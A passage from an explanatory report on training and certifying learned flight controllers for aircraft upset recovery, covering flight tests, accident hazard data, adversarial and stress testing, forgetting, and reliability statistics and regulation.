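Before the flights, the researchers used a simulator to look for versions of the Citation that the controller would fly badly. They listed quantities that their model might have wrong and chose a range for each. The damping of the aircraft's rotation and the effectiveness of its controls could vary by 10 per cent, its resistance to rotation by 5 to 10 per cent, and the position of its centre of gravity by a few centimetres.

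A genetic algorithm then searched for the combination that made the controller follow its commands worst. A second program adjusted Q to improve the controller's performance on an aircraft with that combination. In the full version, engineers repeat both steps until the search finds no aircraft on which the controller performs unacceptably. They then run many random simulations to estimate how often the controller would still fail.

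This is stricter than ordinary domain randomisation, because the search deliberately looks for the combination that makes an aircraft uncontrollable, which random draws may never produce. Like randomisation, though, it can only find problems inside the ranges that engineers chose. A range that reduces the elevator's effect by up to 10 per cent, for example, doesn't include a jammed elevator, which has no effect at all.

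Konatala and colleagues are open about what they did not test. Their list of requirements marks four as unchecked:

- learning in turbulence and wind
- adapting to an engine failure
- the speed and smoothness of the controller's response
- how the aircraft would feel to a pilot

The controller also handled only one axis at a time, and the study did not cover its interaction with a human pilot. A real upset could combine turbulence, a failed engine and a struggling pilot.

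### NASA's Learn-to-Fly project

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project tried to use learning in flight to replace much of the wind-tunnel work in aircraft design. It began with the Impala, a crewed aerobatic jet that made its last flights of this phase in February 2014. A computer in the rear cockpit built a model of the aircraft's aerodynamics while a pilot flew a wide range of manoeuvres, including spins and other departures from controlled flight (Brandon, 2014, *Learn-To-Fly Project Overview*). The crew saw a green light when the model was good and a red one when it needed more data.

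The computer therefore learned from real spins, but the pilot entered them and recovered from them. The Stanford helicopters also relied on a skilled human to do the exploring.

In later tests, the computer also controlled the aircraft, which were all small and unmanned. *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations* describes four gliders, two of them with unusual shapes, and a modified model aeroplane with an engine. The team dropped the gliders from a tethered helium balloon. Each glider began its flight slowly and at a high angle of attack, and risked hitting the tether. A remote pilot flew the powered model and switched on the learning system in various conditions, sometimes after the team had made the aircraft artificially less stable.

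In *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, Snyder, Bacon and colleagues explain that the system used experience to build a model, then used conventional formulas to turn that model into control commands. They avoided reinforcement learning, which learns commands directly from success and failure, because of "the high cost of experiencing failure" in flight.

They still ran into a conflict that affects any controller that learns in the air. To learn how an aircraft responds, the computer has to disturb it with small control movements, but a good controller quickly cancels those disturbances, which leaves less to learn from. On one of the gliders, a joined-wing design called Woodstock, the modelling and control software each worked well alone during development. When the two ran together, some control surfaces began to buzz, and the estimates of how well certain surfaces worked were wrong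 by 30 to 50 per cent. The team tried filtering the data and making the controller less aggressive, without success. The problem disappeared only when they changed the list of mathematical terms the computer could use to build its model.

NASA judged learning controllers feasible after successful flights with one stable and one unstable aircraft. An unstable aircraft is a demanding test because it moves further from steady flight unless the controller keeps correcting it. It is unclear how many attempts failed or whether the project lost any aircraft, so reliability is hard to judge from these successes.

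### Did any of them practise a real failure?

An earlier NASA project came closer to it, with an F-15 whose neural network adjusted the flight controls. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* lists locked and failed control surfaces among the problems the network was meant to handle. In 2006 the network learned in flight while the aircraft's control system imitated such failures. It learned to adjust an existing controller but did not search for new manoeuvres.

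| Programme | Closest thing to a failure in flight | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A | Aggressive manoeuvres, with the policy disconnected near a limit | Automatic monitor and two pilots |
| VENOM F-16s | None announced | Pilot on board with a switch |
| Citation II | Flap and landing-gear changes, and the controller's own errors | Height, pilots and mechanical controls |
| Learn-to-Fly, Impala | Real spins, flown by a pilot | The computer had no control |
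| Learn-to-Fly, small aircraft | Artificially reduced stability | Nobody on board |
| F-15 | Imitated failures of control surfaces | Pilot on board, and failures that existed only in software |

None of these controllers learned by trial and error to recover a real aeroplane from an upset. The F-15 tests suggest that a controller could practise some failures in the air, because software can hold a control surface still as if it had jammed, then release it if the pilot gets into trouble. Nobody can end a spin that way, so a computer could safely practise recovering from one only with a pilot or a parachute ready to stop the spin.

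## Which failures must a controller practise, and where would they come from?

Engineers can use software to simulate a jammed control surface in flight, as on NASA's F-15, but they first have to choose which failures to simulate. Most studies of learned upset recovery have used an undamaged aircraft with working sensors, although real accidents are usually more complicated.

### What goes wrong before an upset

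NASA researchers searched ten databases and found 275 loss-of-control accidents and incidents between 1996 and 2010, all involving commercial aircraft weighing at least 12,500 pounds. These events killed 7,185 people on board. *Aircraft Loss of Control* (Belcastro, 2015) divides what went wrong into 44 kinds of hazard and gives preliminary counts for them, with some events counted under more than one hazard.

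| Group of hazards | Examples | Events, out of 275 |
|---|---|---|
| System and component failures | Broken control, failed engine, false sensor reading | 117 |
| Impaired aircraft | Structural damage, contaminated wing, badly placed load | 86 |
| Crew errors | Wrong control input, ineffective recovery | 160 |
| Weather and disturbed air | Icing, wind shear, another aircraft's wake | 65 |
| Poor visibility | Fog, night | 30 |
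| Obstacles | Fixed or moving | 16 |
| Abnormal response | Oscillation, uncommanded motion | 47 |
| Upsets | Stall, spin, extreme attitude | 188 |

The upset was never the first step in the 253 events where that step could be identified. A failed system or component came first in 84 events, weather in 58, a crew error in 42 and an impaired aircraft in 41. In 170 events, at least three hazards occurred in sequence. A training episode that starts with a healthy aircraft in a spin leaves out what caused the spin, and that cause may still be present during the recovery.

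Birgenair flight 301, a Boeing 757, crashed near Puerto Plata in the Dominican Republic in February 1996. Its pitot tubes, which help to measure airspeed, had been left uncovered for three or four days before the flight, and one may have been blocked. The pilot's instrument showed about 350 knots when the true speed was about 220. The autopilot used the false reading, so it raised the nose and slowed the aircraft further. The crew got warnings of excessive speed and then of an imminent stall, and they realised too late which was right. All 189 people on board died. A policy that had practised stalls only with correct airspeed readings would have received the same false reading.

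The training set also needs the right starting heights. Of the 275 events, NASA counts 79 in the initial climb, more than in any other phase, with 41 in cruise and 34 on approach. An aircraft in its initial climb may not have the 4,000 feet that Sayyed and colleagues' policy used to recover from a spin.

### How combinations multiply

With 44 kinds of hazard, there are 44 × 43 / 2 = 946 possible pairs and 13,244 possible sets of three. Suppose each hazard can have five levels of severity, such as a control surface jammed at five different angles. Each set of three then has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions. The order can matter too, and three hazards can occur in six orders, which brings the total to

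13,244 × 125 × 6 ≈ 9.9 million

A fourth hazard raises the number of combinations to about 2 billion. Many of these are impossible or make no difference to the controls (fog does not change how a wing stalls, for example), so a controller would need to practise fewer. Simulators can run many episodes, but a policy needs many attempts at a problem to learn from it, so practising every combination of even four hazards is probably impractical.

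Starting at the extremes can reduce the work. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes tests of a car that had learned stunts. Failures tended to occur at the ends of the ranges, such as the highest reverse speed, so the method tests the ends before searching the rest. This would work less well for a stall, which begins at a critical angle in the middle of the range.

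### Rebuilding accidents from reports

Accident reports and flight recorders are the only source of failures certain to be realistic. They can also contain combinations of failures that nobody would have thought to include. Neil Williams saved himself with an idea from a report about another pilot's broken wing.

Engineers would recreate the aircraft, weather and faults from an accident report in a simulator, then vary the details so that the policy could not memorise one accident. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) similarly builds test scenarios for self-driving cars from failure records. The paper notes that users generally choose what to vary in simulated searches for failures, and that these searches don't draw directly on crash records.

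The main weakness of accident reports is how few there are. The NASA set contains about 18 events a year from around the world, spread over many types of aircraft, and the first cause of 22 events is unknown. Fatal loss of control has become very rare in fly-by-wire jets, so engineers designing a controller for a new airliner would have to rely mostly on accidents to older designs. Reports also describe what the crew did, which is often different from what would have worked. The policy would have to discover what works by practising in the simulator, which may model a damaged or stalled aircraft inaccurately.

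### Crashing drones on purpose

If accidents are too rare, researchers can cause them with aircraft that are cheap to repair. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a small hobby drone into things 11,500 times during 40 hours of flying in 20 indoor places. A replaceable plastic hull protected the rotors.

The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point and picked another direction. The accelerometer recorded the moment of impact, so nobody had to label the pictures from the drone's camera by hand. A program marked the first pictures of each flight as safe and the last ones as unsafe, and discarded those in between. A neural network learned to tell the two kinds apart. The researchers then collected harder examples by letting the trained network fly the drone, which now crashed only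 when the network was wrong.

To steer the drone, the network rated how safe the left part, the right part and the whole of the picture looked. If the whole picture looked safe, the drone flew forward, turning slightly towards the safer side. Otherwise it stopped and turned until the way ahead looked clear.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone five times in each of six places, two of which it had seen in training. On average, it flew two to nine times as far before a collision as a drone steered by a network that estimated distances. The gap was largest beside a glass door, which the distance-estimating network tended not to detect. People steering by the same camera picture flew further than the drone in four of the places, but the drone flew further in a narrow corridor (115 metres to 96) and in the same corridor filled with chairs (87 to 69).

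Human demonstrations could not have provided this data, because people rarely fly into obstacles they can avoid. But the labels were crude, separating only near from far. *Collision Replay* (2021) rebuilt the method and compared it with a network that learned to predict how far away the next collision was. The newer network was slightly better even at separating near from far.

The drone learned to avoid collisions but not what to do after one. It received no reward, so this was not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It also flew slowly and upright and could usually continue after a bump, whereas most failures would wreck an aeroplane that practised spins this way.

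Researchers at Delft University of Technology came closer to an upset by making three types of small drone lose control 172 times (Altena, van Beers and de Visser, 2023, *Loss-of-Control Prediction of a Quadcopter Using Recurrent Neural Networks*). In most flights, the pilot demanded a rotation of 2,000 degrees per second around the vertical axis. The drone wobbled more and more until it flipped over and crashed. The researchers defined loss of control as the moment when the roll or pitch angle passed 90 degrees.

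They trained networks on flights of the smallest drone to estimate how many seconds remained before it lost control. The networks typically recognised the dangerous manoeuvre about two seconds before the loss of control, with a typical error of 0.4 seconds. The clearest warning was in the commands to the rotors, which reached their limits before the drone flipped. The networks also recognised the manoeuvre with extra weight, with other propellers and on the two larger drones, although their estimates of the time left were less accurate.

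The researchers then made the drone lose control by commanding a fast pitch rotation instead. They tested the networks on the two flights that gave the most warning, and none of the networks detected the danger. Altena and colleagues conclude that the method is limited to the kinds of failure it has been trained on. They also say that full-size aircraft would need failure data from simulators or other artificial sources, because researchers can't crash enough of them to collect real data.

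### Near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents and leave the aircraft intact. They are hard to recognise because a controller can mask a growing problem by correcting more strongly. In another Delft study, *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026) cut 10 or 15 per cent off one propeller of a quadrotor. At 30 per cent damage, the drone consistently flew away out of control. They analysed 247 flights that ended without a crash, including some with undamaged propellers.

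A system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each measurement correlates more strongly with the one before it. The method relies on this effect, and the researchers calculated the correlation for the speed of each rotor. A random value from the flights with 15 per cent damage was higher than one from the undamaged flights 76 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent damage the figure was 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

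This could help engineers find the dangerous moments in thousands of hours of ordinary flight records and use them as starting points for training. But van Beers and colleagues point out that the signal does not show how far away the limit is, what the cause is or how to correct it. Near misses also end before the part a recovery controller most needs to practise.

### The Gremlin and the Angel

Engineers can inject as many faults as they like in a simulator, but they have to decide which ones. One option is to let a second program choose them. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion (2024), in *Enhanced Safety Through AI*, trained a policy called the Angel to fly a simulated Airbus A320 while another, the Gremlin, tried to make it stall. (Gremlins were the creatures that British pilots in the Second World War blamed for faults in their aircraft.)

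The Angel controlled the elevator and the thrust, and earned reward mainly for reaching a target height and speed. The Gremlin could only add an error of up to 10 degrees in either direction to the angle of attack that the Angel received, and earned reward when the true angle exceeded 15 degrees and the wing lost lift. As the Angel learned to cope with one pattern of errors, the Gremlin had to find another, so the practice kept getting harder without an engineer adjusting it.

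The Angel first practised alone. After the Gremlin joined, the Angel needed about 150 rounds of training to stop stalling. Each round had 256 two-minute flights, so learning about one faulty sensor took about 1,280 hours of simulated flight.

Koopman and Zammit-Mangion then compared this Angel with one that had trained alone. Each had to recover from 400 stalls per test, at heights from 20,000 to 32,000 feet, and then reach a target height and speed.

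| Training and sensor | Height lost | Time above 15 degrees | Reached target height | Reached target speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, sensor working | 1,364 ft | 0.5 s | 32% | 100% |
| Alone, reading drifts down | 1,551 ft | 35.2 s | 16% | 0% |
| Alone, reading drifts up | 1,531 ft | 35.8 s | 16% | 0% |
| With Gremlin, sensor working | 1,387 ft | 10.2 s | 82% | 90% |
| With Gremlin, reading drifts down | 1,410 ft | 10.2 s | 77% | 93% |
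| With Gremlin, reading drifts up | 1,385 ft | 10.5 s | 79% | 91% |

The Gremlin clearly helped when the reading drifted. But with a working sensor, the Angel trained with the Gremlin spent about 20 times as long above an angle of attack of 15 degrees as the one trained without it. It may have learned to rely less on the angle-of-attack reading, even when the reading was correct. The average reward hardly changed (277.5 without the Gremlin and 272.3 with it), so an engineer who looked only at the reward would have missed this. Each kind of training had only one run, so some of the difference could be chance.

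The researchers also moved the aircraft's centre of gravity 50 inches forwards or backwards, a change that was not in the Angel's training. The Angel still recovered from stalls, but reached its target height only 30 to 61 per cent of the time, depending on where it started. The researchers take the results as evidence that the Angel understands the aircraft, which overstates what the results show. A Gremlin can find only the weaknesses exposed by the actions engineers give it, and this one could not jam a control, stop an engine or put ice on the wing. The study also left out spins.

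### Looking for the likeliest failure

A powerful enough adversary can always crash the aeroplane, for example with an extreme downdraught, and practising against a failure that no controller could prevent teaches the policy nothing. Adaptive stress testing avoids this problem by searching for the most likely way to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that gives pilots instructions for avoiding mid-air collisions and has since become an international standard.

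The search program is itself a reinforcement learner, but it controls the disturbances, such as wind or sensor noise, instead of the aircraft. If a path to failure needs disturbances x₁, x₂ and so on, its probability is

P = p(x₁) × p(x₂) × p(x₃) × …

At each step, the program's reward is the logarithm of that step's probability. These rewards add up to the logarithm of P, so the path with the highest total is also the most likely one. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) sets out the version for ACAS X, in which a failure means that two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. A path that ends without a failure receives an infinite penalty.

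Suppose a learned stall recovery fails in a gust that occurs once in a million flights. It also fails when three ordinary, independent disturbances coincide, each with a probability of 1 in 50. That combination has a probability of 1 in 125,000, eight times that of the gust, so engineers should fix it first. Random testing would need about 125,000 flights to find it once. The Gremlin earned the same reward for any stall, so its training would not favour the more likely failure.

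The method needs no access to the controller's internals, so it suits neural networks. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that it found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing had found none.

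Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. Engineers could use it to find upsets that a conventional controller recovers from but a learned policy does not. The learned policy should practise those cases most, because they are where using it would make the aircraft less safe.

The search results are only as accurate as the probabilities engineers assign to the faults. If three faults each have a 1 in 1,000 chance and engineers treat them as independent, the chance of all three is 1 in a billion, and the search will rank the combination very low. But one fault can cause others. On the Birgenair flight, one false reading led to most of what followed. If the first fault causes each of the others half the time, the chance of all three is 1 in 4,000.

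Stress testing can miss failures. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that it gives no guarantees because it does not cover every scenario. Stress testing can also find failures that exist only in the simulator. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses a limited number of tests on the target system to learn which simulated failures to trust. In driving and robot tasks, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

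### Forgetting past failures

Once a policy learns to avoid a failure, it gathers fewer examples of that failure to train on, and may start failing again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game. A player on a hill can step left or right and earns more reward higher up, but falls off if it goes too far. The program used a neural network to predict the future reward of each step, and soon learned to stop before the edge. As training continued, falls made up less and less of its data. The network went back to predicting that higher was always better, and the player walked off the edge again.

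A large penalty for falling does not solve this, because the penalty disappears from the data along with the falls. Lipton and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a permanent store of dangerous states, meaning those that came shortly before a fall. Half of its training examples always came from this store. Its output, F, is the predicted probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. The main network then learned to predict

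reward + best predicted future reward − λ × F

where λ sets the strength of the "fear". With this change, the player stopped falling off the hill after at most 14 falls. Simply replaying the catastrophes more often to the original network did not help.

The warning has to come early enough for the controller to recover. In a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, some runs failed because the network predicted danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. Sayyed and colleagues' F-18 needed about 4,000 feet to recover and fell at 208 feet per second, so a useful warning would have to come at least 19 seconds before it hit the ground.

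The program scored higher in all three Atari games, but in one it lost lives about as often as before. The supporting proof assumes that a good policy rarely enters dangerous states. That is reasonable for an autopilot in normal flight, but a recovery policy starts every episode in a dangerous state.

Forgetting matters most in online learning, where a controller keeps training as it flies. A controller that stores only its last million measurements, at ten a second, would have no record of an upset after 28 hours of normal flight. Forgetting is less of a problem for a policy that trains only on upsets, and a policy frozen after training cannot forget. When Han and colleagues taught a drone to fly upside down, they guarded against forgetting by continuing to start some episodes from situations the policy had already mastered.

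### Overfitting to a list of failures

Even a policy that still handles every failure it practised may be unable to handle a slightly different one. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to keep a small simulated aeroplane on a path after one of its ailerons or its rudder jammed. During training, the jammed surface stayed fixed at up to half of its full deflection. They then tested the policies on "flutter", in which the faulty surface jumped to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second for up to 10 seconds.

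Every policy received correct information about which surface had failed and where it was. The standard network took this information as extra inputs. In the other designs, a second network used it to adjust the policy's internal parameters, so each failure got a somewhat different controller. The table gives the largest distance from the path in each set of tests.

| Policy | Aileron jammed | Aileron flutter | Rudder jammed | Rudder flutter |
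|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 21 m | 34 m | 37 m | 160 m |
| Second network rescales the signals | 19 m | 24 m | 21 m | 27 m |
| Second network adjusts the weights | 20 m | 20 m | 22 m | 30 m |

The standard network coped with all the jams, including positions between those it had practised, so it would have passed a test on jams alone. It did worst on rudder failures, which were half as common in training as failures of the two ailerons combined. Marquis and Farhood suggest that this imbalance was part of the reason.

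A better design helped, but not reliably. The weight-adjusting policy strayed by more than 150 metres under rudder flutter when its second network was of intermediate size, though it did much better with a smaller or larger one. All the policies also relied on correct information about the fault, which the Birgenair crew did not have.

### Requirements for other safety-critical controllers

Engineers who train a controller for a power station, a ship or a self-driving truck face most of the same problems, and the results from flight suggest some requirements for them:

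- Start some episodes before the first fault, in normal operation. None of the NASA events with a known first step began with the upset itself, and a controller has to handle the faults that lead to an emergency as well as the emergency.
- Include false readings, then test again with working sensors. The Angel trained with the Gremlin was better with a faulty sensor but stayed stalled for longer with a good one.
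- Report the worst result for each kind of failure separately. An average over all of Marquis and Farhood's jams would have made the rudder look safer than it was.
- Keep at least one whole kind of failure out of training and use it only for the final test. The Delft networks coped with new weights, propellers and drones, and only the pitch flights revealed that they had learned a single kind of accident.
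- If the controller keeps learning in service, store its past failures permanently and make it practise them. Lipton and colleagues' player walked off the hill again after it had learned not to.
- Search for likely failures, especially those that the existing controller would have avoided. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) already discusses adaptive stress testing for ships.
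- Reproduce a sample of the simulated failures on real equipment where this is safe, because some of them will turn out to be faults in the simulator.

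## How much evidence would show that a learned controller is safe enough?

Even a controller trained on a wide range of failures will sometimes fail. Before relying on it, engineers need a limit on how often it may fail and evidence that it stays below that limit. For large civil aircraft, the limit is so low that testing alone cannot show that a controller meets it.

### The one-in-a-billion target

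US and European regulators require catastrophic failures of a large aeroplane's systems to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as no more than about one per billion flight hours. A catastrophic failure is usually one that destroys the aircraft and kills most of the people on board.

The figure comes from old accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

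(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The target therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure, such as the loss of all pitch control. A single component may fail much more often, as long as other components can do its job. Small aircraft have easier targets, and FAA guidance has long allowed about one catastrophic failure per million hours in the simplest single-engine aeroplanes.

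For hardware, engineers measure how often each part breaks and combine the results. Software fails when some input exposes a mistake in its design, and nobody has a good way to predict how often that will happen. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from how a program was developed, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. The standard instead requires a strict development process in which engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and test both.

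A neural network does not fit this process well because no particular number inside it corresponds to a requirement such as "lower the angle of attack before rolling", so engineers need either a measured failure rate or a new way to check the network.

### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose a controller has a probability p of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance to 5 per cent:

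(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / N

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. A controller that failed more often than 3/N would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through N trials without a failure. The same rule works for flight hours.

| Record with no failures | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 17 trials, as with the Citation's continuous learning in roll | 16 per cent per trial |
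| 60 trials | 5 per cent per trial |
| 1,000 trials | 0.3 per cent per trial |
| 3 million flight hours | 1 per million hours |
| 3 billion flight hours | 1 per billion hours |

Three billion hours is more than all fly-by-wire airliners have ever flown. If the 293 million flights in Airbus's count lasted two hours on average, they total about 590 million hours, a fifth of what is needed. A test fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to reach three billion.

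A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the controller stays the same, so in principle engineers who retrain it have to start counting again. A controller that learns online breaks this assumption because it changes during the test.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether any statistical method could avoid this problem. Their target was even stricter than the regulators': a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies tested at once.

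They then considered the usual practice of testing a program, fixing each fault and testing again. If each fix made the program more reliable by a predictable amount, engineers could extrapolate from a short test. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. A line fitted to these results suggested that each fix cut the failure rate about fourfold. At that pace, 23 fixes would meet the target, but the 23rd fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

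Showing that a learned policy is safe enough is harder than showing it for an ordinary program, because retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation, while fixing a program usually leaves most of it unchanged. Retraining can also bring back old failures, as Lipton and colleagues found when their player started walking off the hill again.

Finally, Butler and Finelli criticized the case for redundancy. In a redundant system, three teams might each write a version of the software, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure per 100 million hours, and engineers could test each version individually.

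The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that failures are independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People tend to make the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A long test can't establish independence either. If joint failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely find none, even though the real rate could be a thousand times higher than the calculated one.

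If three learned policies all trained in the same simulator, they would probably share even more weaknesses than three human teams. An error in the simulator's tables could lead all three policies to the same bad recovery, and the majority vote would not help.

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a weaker target or give up trying to demonstrate the original one by experiment, and they liked neither option. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Their argument is convincing for testing that treats the software as a black box. Certifying a learned controller requires some other kind of knowledge in addition to such tests, and there are three main proposals.

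### Making rare failures common

In a simulator, engineers can make rare conditions happen more often and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the real probability of a disturbance x and q(x) is its probability in the simulator, each failure counts as

p(x) / q(x)

failures instead of one. Suppose a policy fails only in a kind of gust that occurs on one flight in a million. Engineers put that gust into half of 10,000 simulated flights, and the policy fails in 200. Each failure counts as 0.000001 / 0.5, or two millionths, so the estimated failure rate is

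200 × 0.000002 / 10,000 = 0.00000004

or one flight in 25 million. Ordinary random testing would need about 25 million flights to find a single failure.

Another method, splitting, reaches a rare failure in stages. The simulator saves every run in which the aircraft comes close to stalling, starts many new runs from those moments, and saves the ones that get closer still. If one run in ten reaches the next stage, six stages of a few thousand runs each reach events with a probability of one in a million. Adaptive stress testing, by contrast, looks for the most likely failure but does not calculate the total probability of failure.

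These methods make the number of runs manageable, but like stress testing, they still depend on the probabilities engineers assign and on the accuracy of the simulator. If the estimated probability of the gust is ten times too low, the estimated failure rate will be too. Importance sampling can also miss a whole type of failure if engineers never make its cause more common in the simulation.

### Proving what a network will do

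Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input within a range, including the infinitely many that no test will ever try. A toy network for stall recovery might have one internal unit and one output:

h = the larger of 0 and (angle of attack − 14)

elevator command = 0.5 − 1.5 × h

A negative command pushes the nose down. Suppose engineers want to know whether the network always does this between 16 and 20 degrees. In that range h is between 2 and 6, so the command is between −2.5 and −8.5. It is therefore negative at every angle in the range, and the engineers can show this without running any tests.

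Real networks are much harder to check. Each unit of this kind can be on or off, so every added unit doubles the number of possible patterns. Verification programs calculate bounds like the ones above to rule out most patterns, then examine the rest separately. In 2017 researchers at Stanford used a program called Reluplex on 45 networks built for a drone version of ACAS X, each with 300 such units. They proved some of the desired properties and found inputs that violated others. Flight control policies can be similarly small, which makes them easier to verify than the huge networks behind chatbots.

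Even if engineers prove that the network pushes the nose down, the aeroplane might still hit the ground. To prove that it recovers, they have to combine the network with equations for the aircraft's motion and calculate bounds that contain every state it could reach after each step. These bounds tend to widen at every step, until they include crashes that could never happen. The equations also come from the same kind of aerodynamic tables as the simulator, so any errors in the tables carry over into the proof.

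Verification also requires somebody to write down the property to prove, and a sensible rule might forbid an unusual recovery that works. A rule that the controller must always roll towards upright would reject the inverted recovery that Demir and colleagues' policy learned and the one Neil Williams used to save himself. Verification is better suited to broad rules, such as keeping the load factor within what the wings can bear.

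### Letting the learned part fail

An aircraft can meet the target even if its learned controller does not, provided that a monitor and a backup controller catch its mistakes. Suppose the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to catch one mistake in a million. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the aircraft crashes at a rate of

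(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 1,000,000) = 1 per billion hours

Engineers could estimate the first number from several thousand hours of testing. Estimating the second by testing alone would require 3 million trials without a failure. But a monitor can be a short conventional program that engineers can develop under existing standards and perhaps verify completely. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers have to plan for this from the start, because formal methods and reliability calculations are manageable only when a system has few parts that interact in simple ways.

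This is the most practical of the three replies, but Butler and Finelli's objection to redundancy applies here too. Suppose one in a thousand of the learned controller's mistakes comes from a false airspeed reading, and the monitor misses the mistake because it uses the same reading. These cases alone would cause a crash every million hours, a thousand times the target rate. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors, and engineers have to look for other causes of failure that the two parts share.

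In a flat spin with no known recovery, the learned controller has no backup, so engineers have to judge it by its own record.

### What 1,000 successful simulations are worth

Sayyed and Sinha started their simulated F-18 from 1,000 random conditions, and it reached its target consistently. If that means 1,000 successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, but only for starts chosen in the same way, in the same simulator.

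Real upsets may start differently from simulated ones. If a tenth of real upsets were fast flat spins, which the 1,000 runs left out, and the controller failed in all of them, its true failure rate would be at least 10 per cent, but the simulation results would be the same.

The simulator may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that its tables contain an error that makes the recovery fail in a real aircraft. Even if the controller fails in only 0.3 per cent of upsets when the tables are right, the overall chance of failure is

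0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.003 = 5.3 per cent

A million successful runs would reduce the second term almost to zero, but the total would still be 5 per cent because every run uses the same tables.

Real flights are the only direct way to reduce that 5 per cent. For the kinds of upset the crew flew, sixty successful recoveries in a real aircraft would put the upper bound at about 5 per cent without any assumption about the simulator. If the aircraft lost as much height as the simulator predicted in even ten real spins, that would be better evidence about the tables than another million simulated spins.

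A success rate per recovery is different from a failure rate per flight hour. If a controller fails in 0.3 per cent of upsets, and the aircraft has one upset every 100,000 hours, the controller fails about once in 33 million hours. The rarity of upsets makes it easier to show that a controller is safe enough if it acts only in emergencies, but a controller that flies the whole time can also fail between upsets.

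### What regulators say

By late 2026, neither the European nor the American regulator had a finished set of rules for approving a learned flight controller. Both look at how engineers develop and check the system, and neither treats testing as enough to show that it is safe.

EASA, the European regulator, sets out its approach in concept papers before it writes rules. The 2024 issue covered systems that assist or cooperate with people, using models that engineers freeze before approval. A new draft, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent, according to EASA (2026). The agency published it in June and took comments until 12 August. Its announcement does not mention learning that continues in flight.

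The binding rules are further behind. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for AI, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from a fixed dataset, but leave reinforcement learning for a later extension, as Unmanned Airspace reported. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific areas of aviation.

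In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that using AI must not lower the level of safety expected of aviation. It accepts that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, so engineers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it performs safely within them, with evidence from normal, abnormal and extreme cases. The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how far people rely on the system. EASA also wants developers to show that their training data are representative, control changes to the system, and monitor its performance in service.

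These demands are reasonable for a frozen policy in ordinary flight. They are difficult to meet for upset recovery, because an upset often begins when an aircraft leaves the conditions its designers planned for. They are even harder to meet with online learning.

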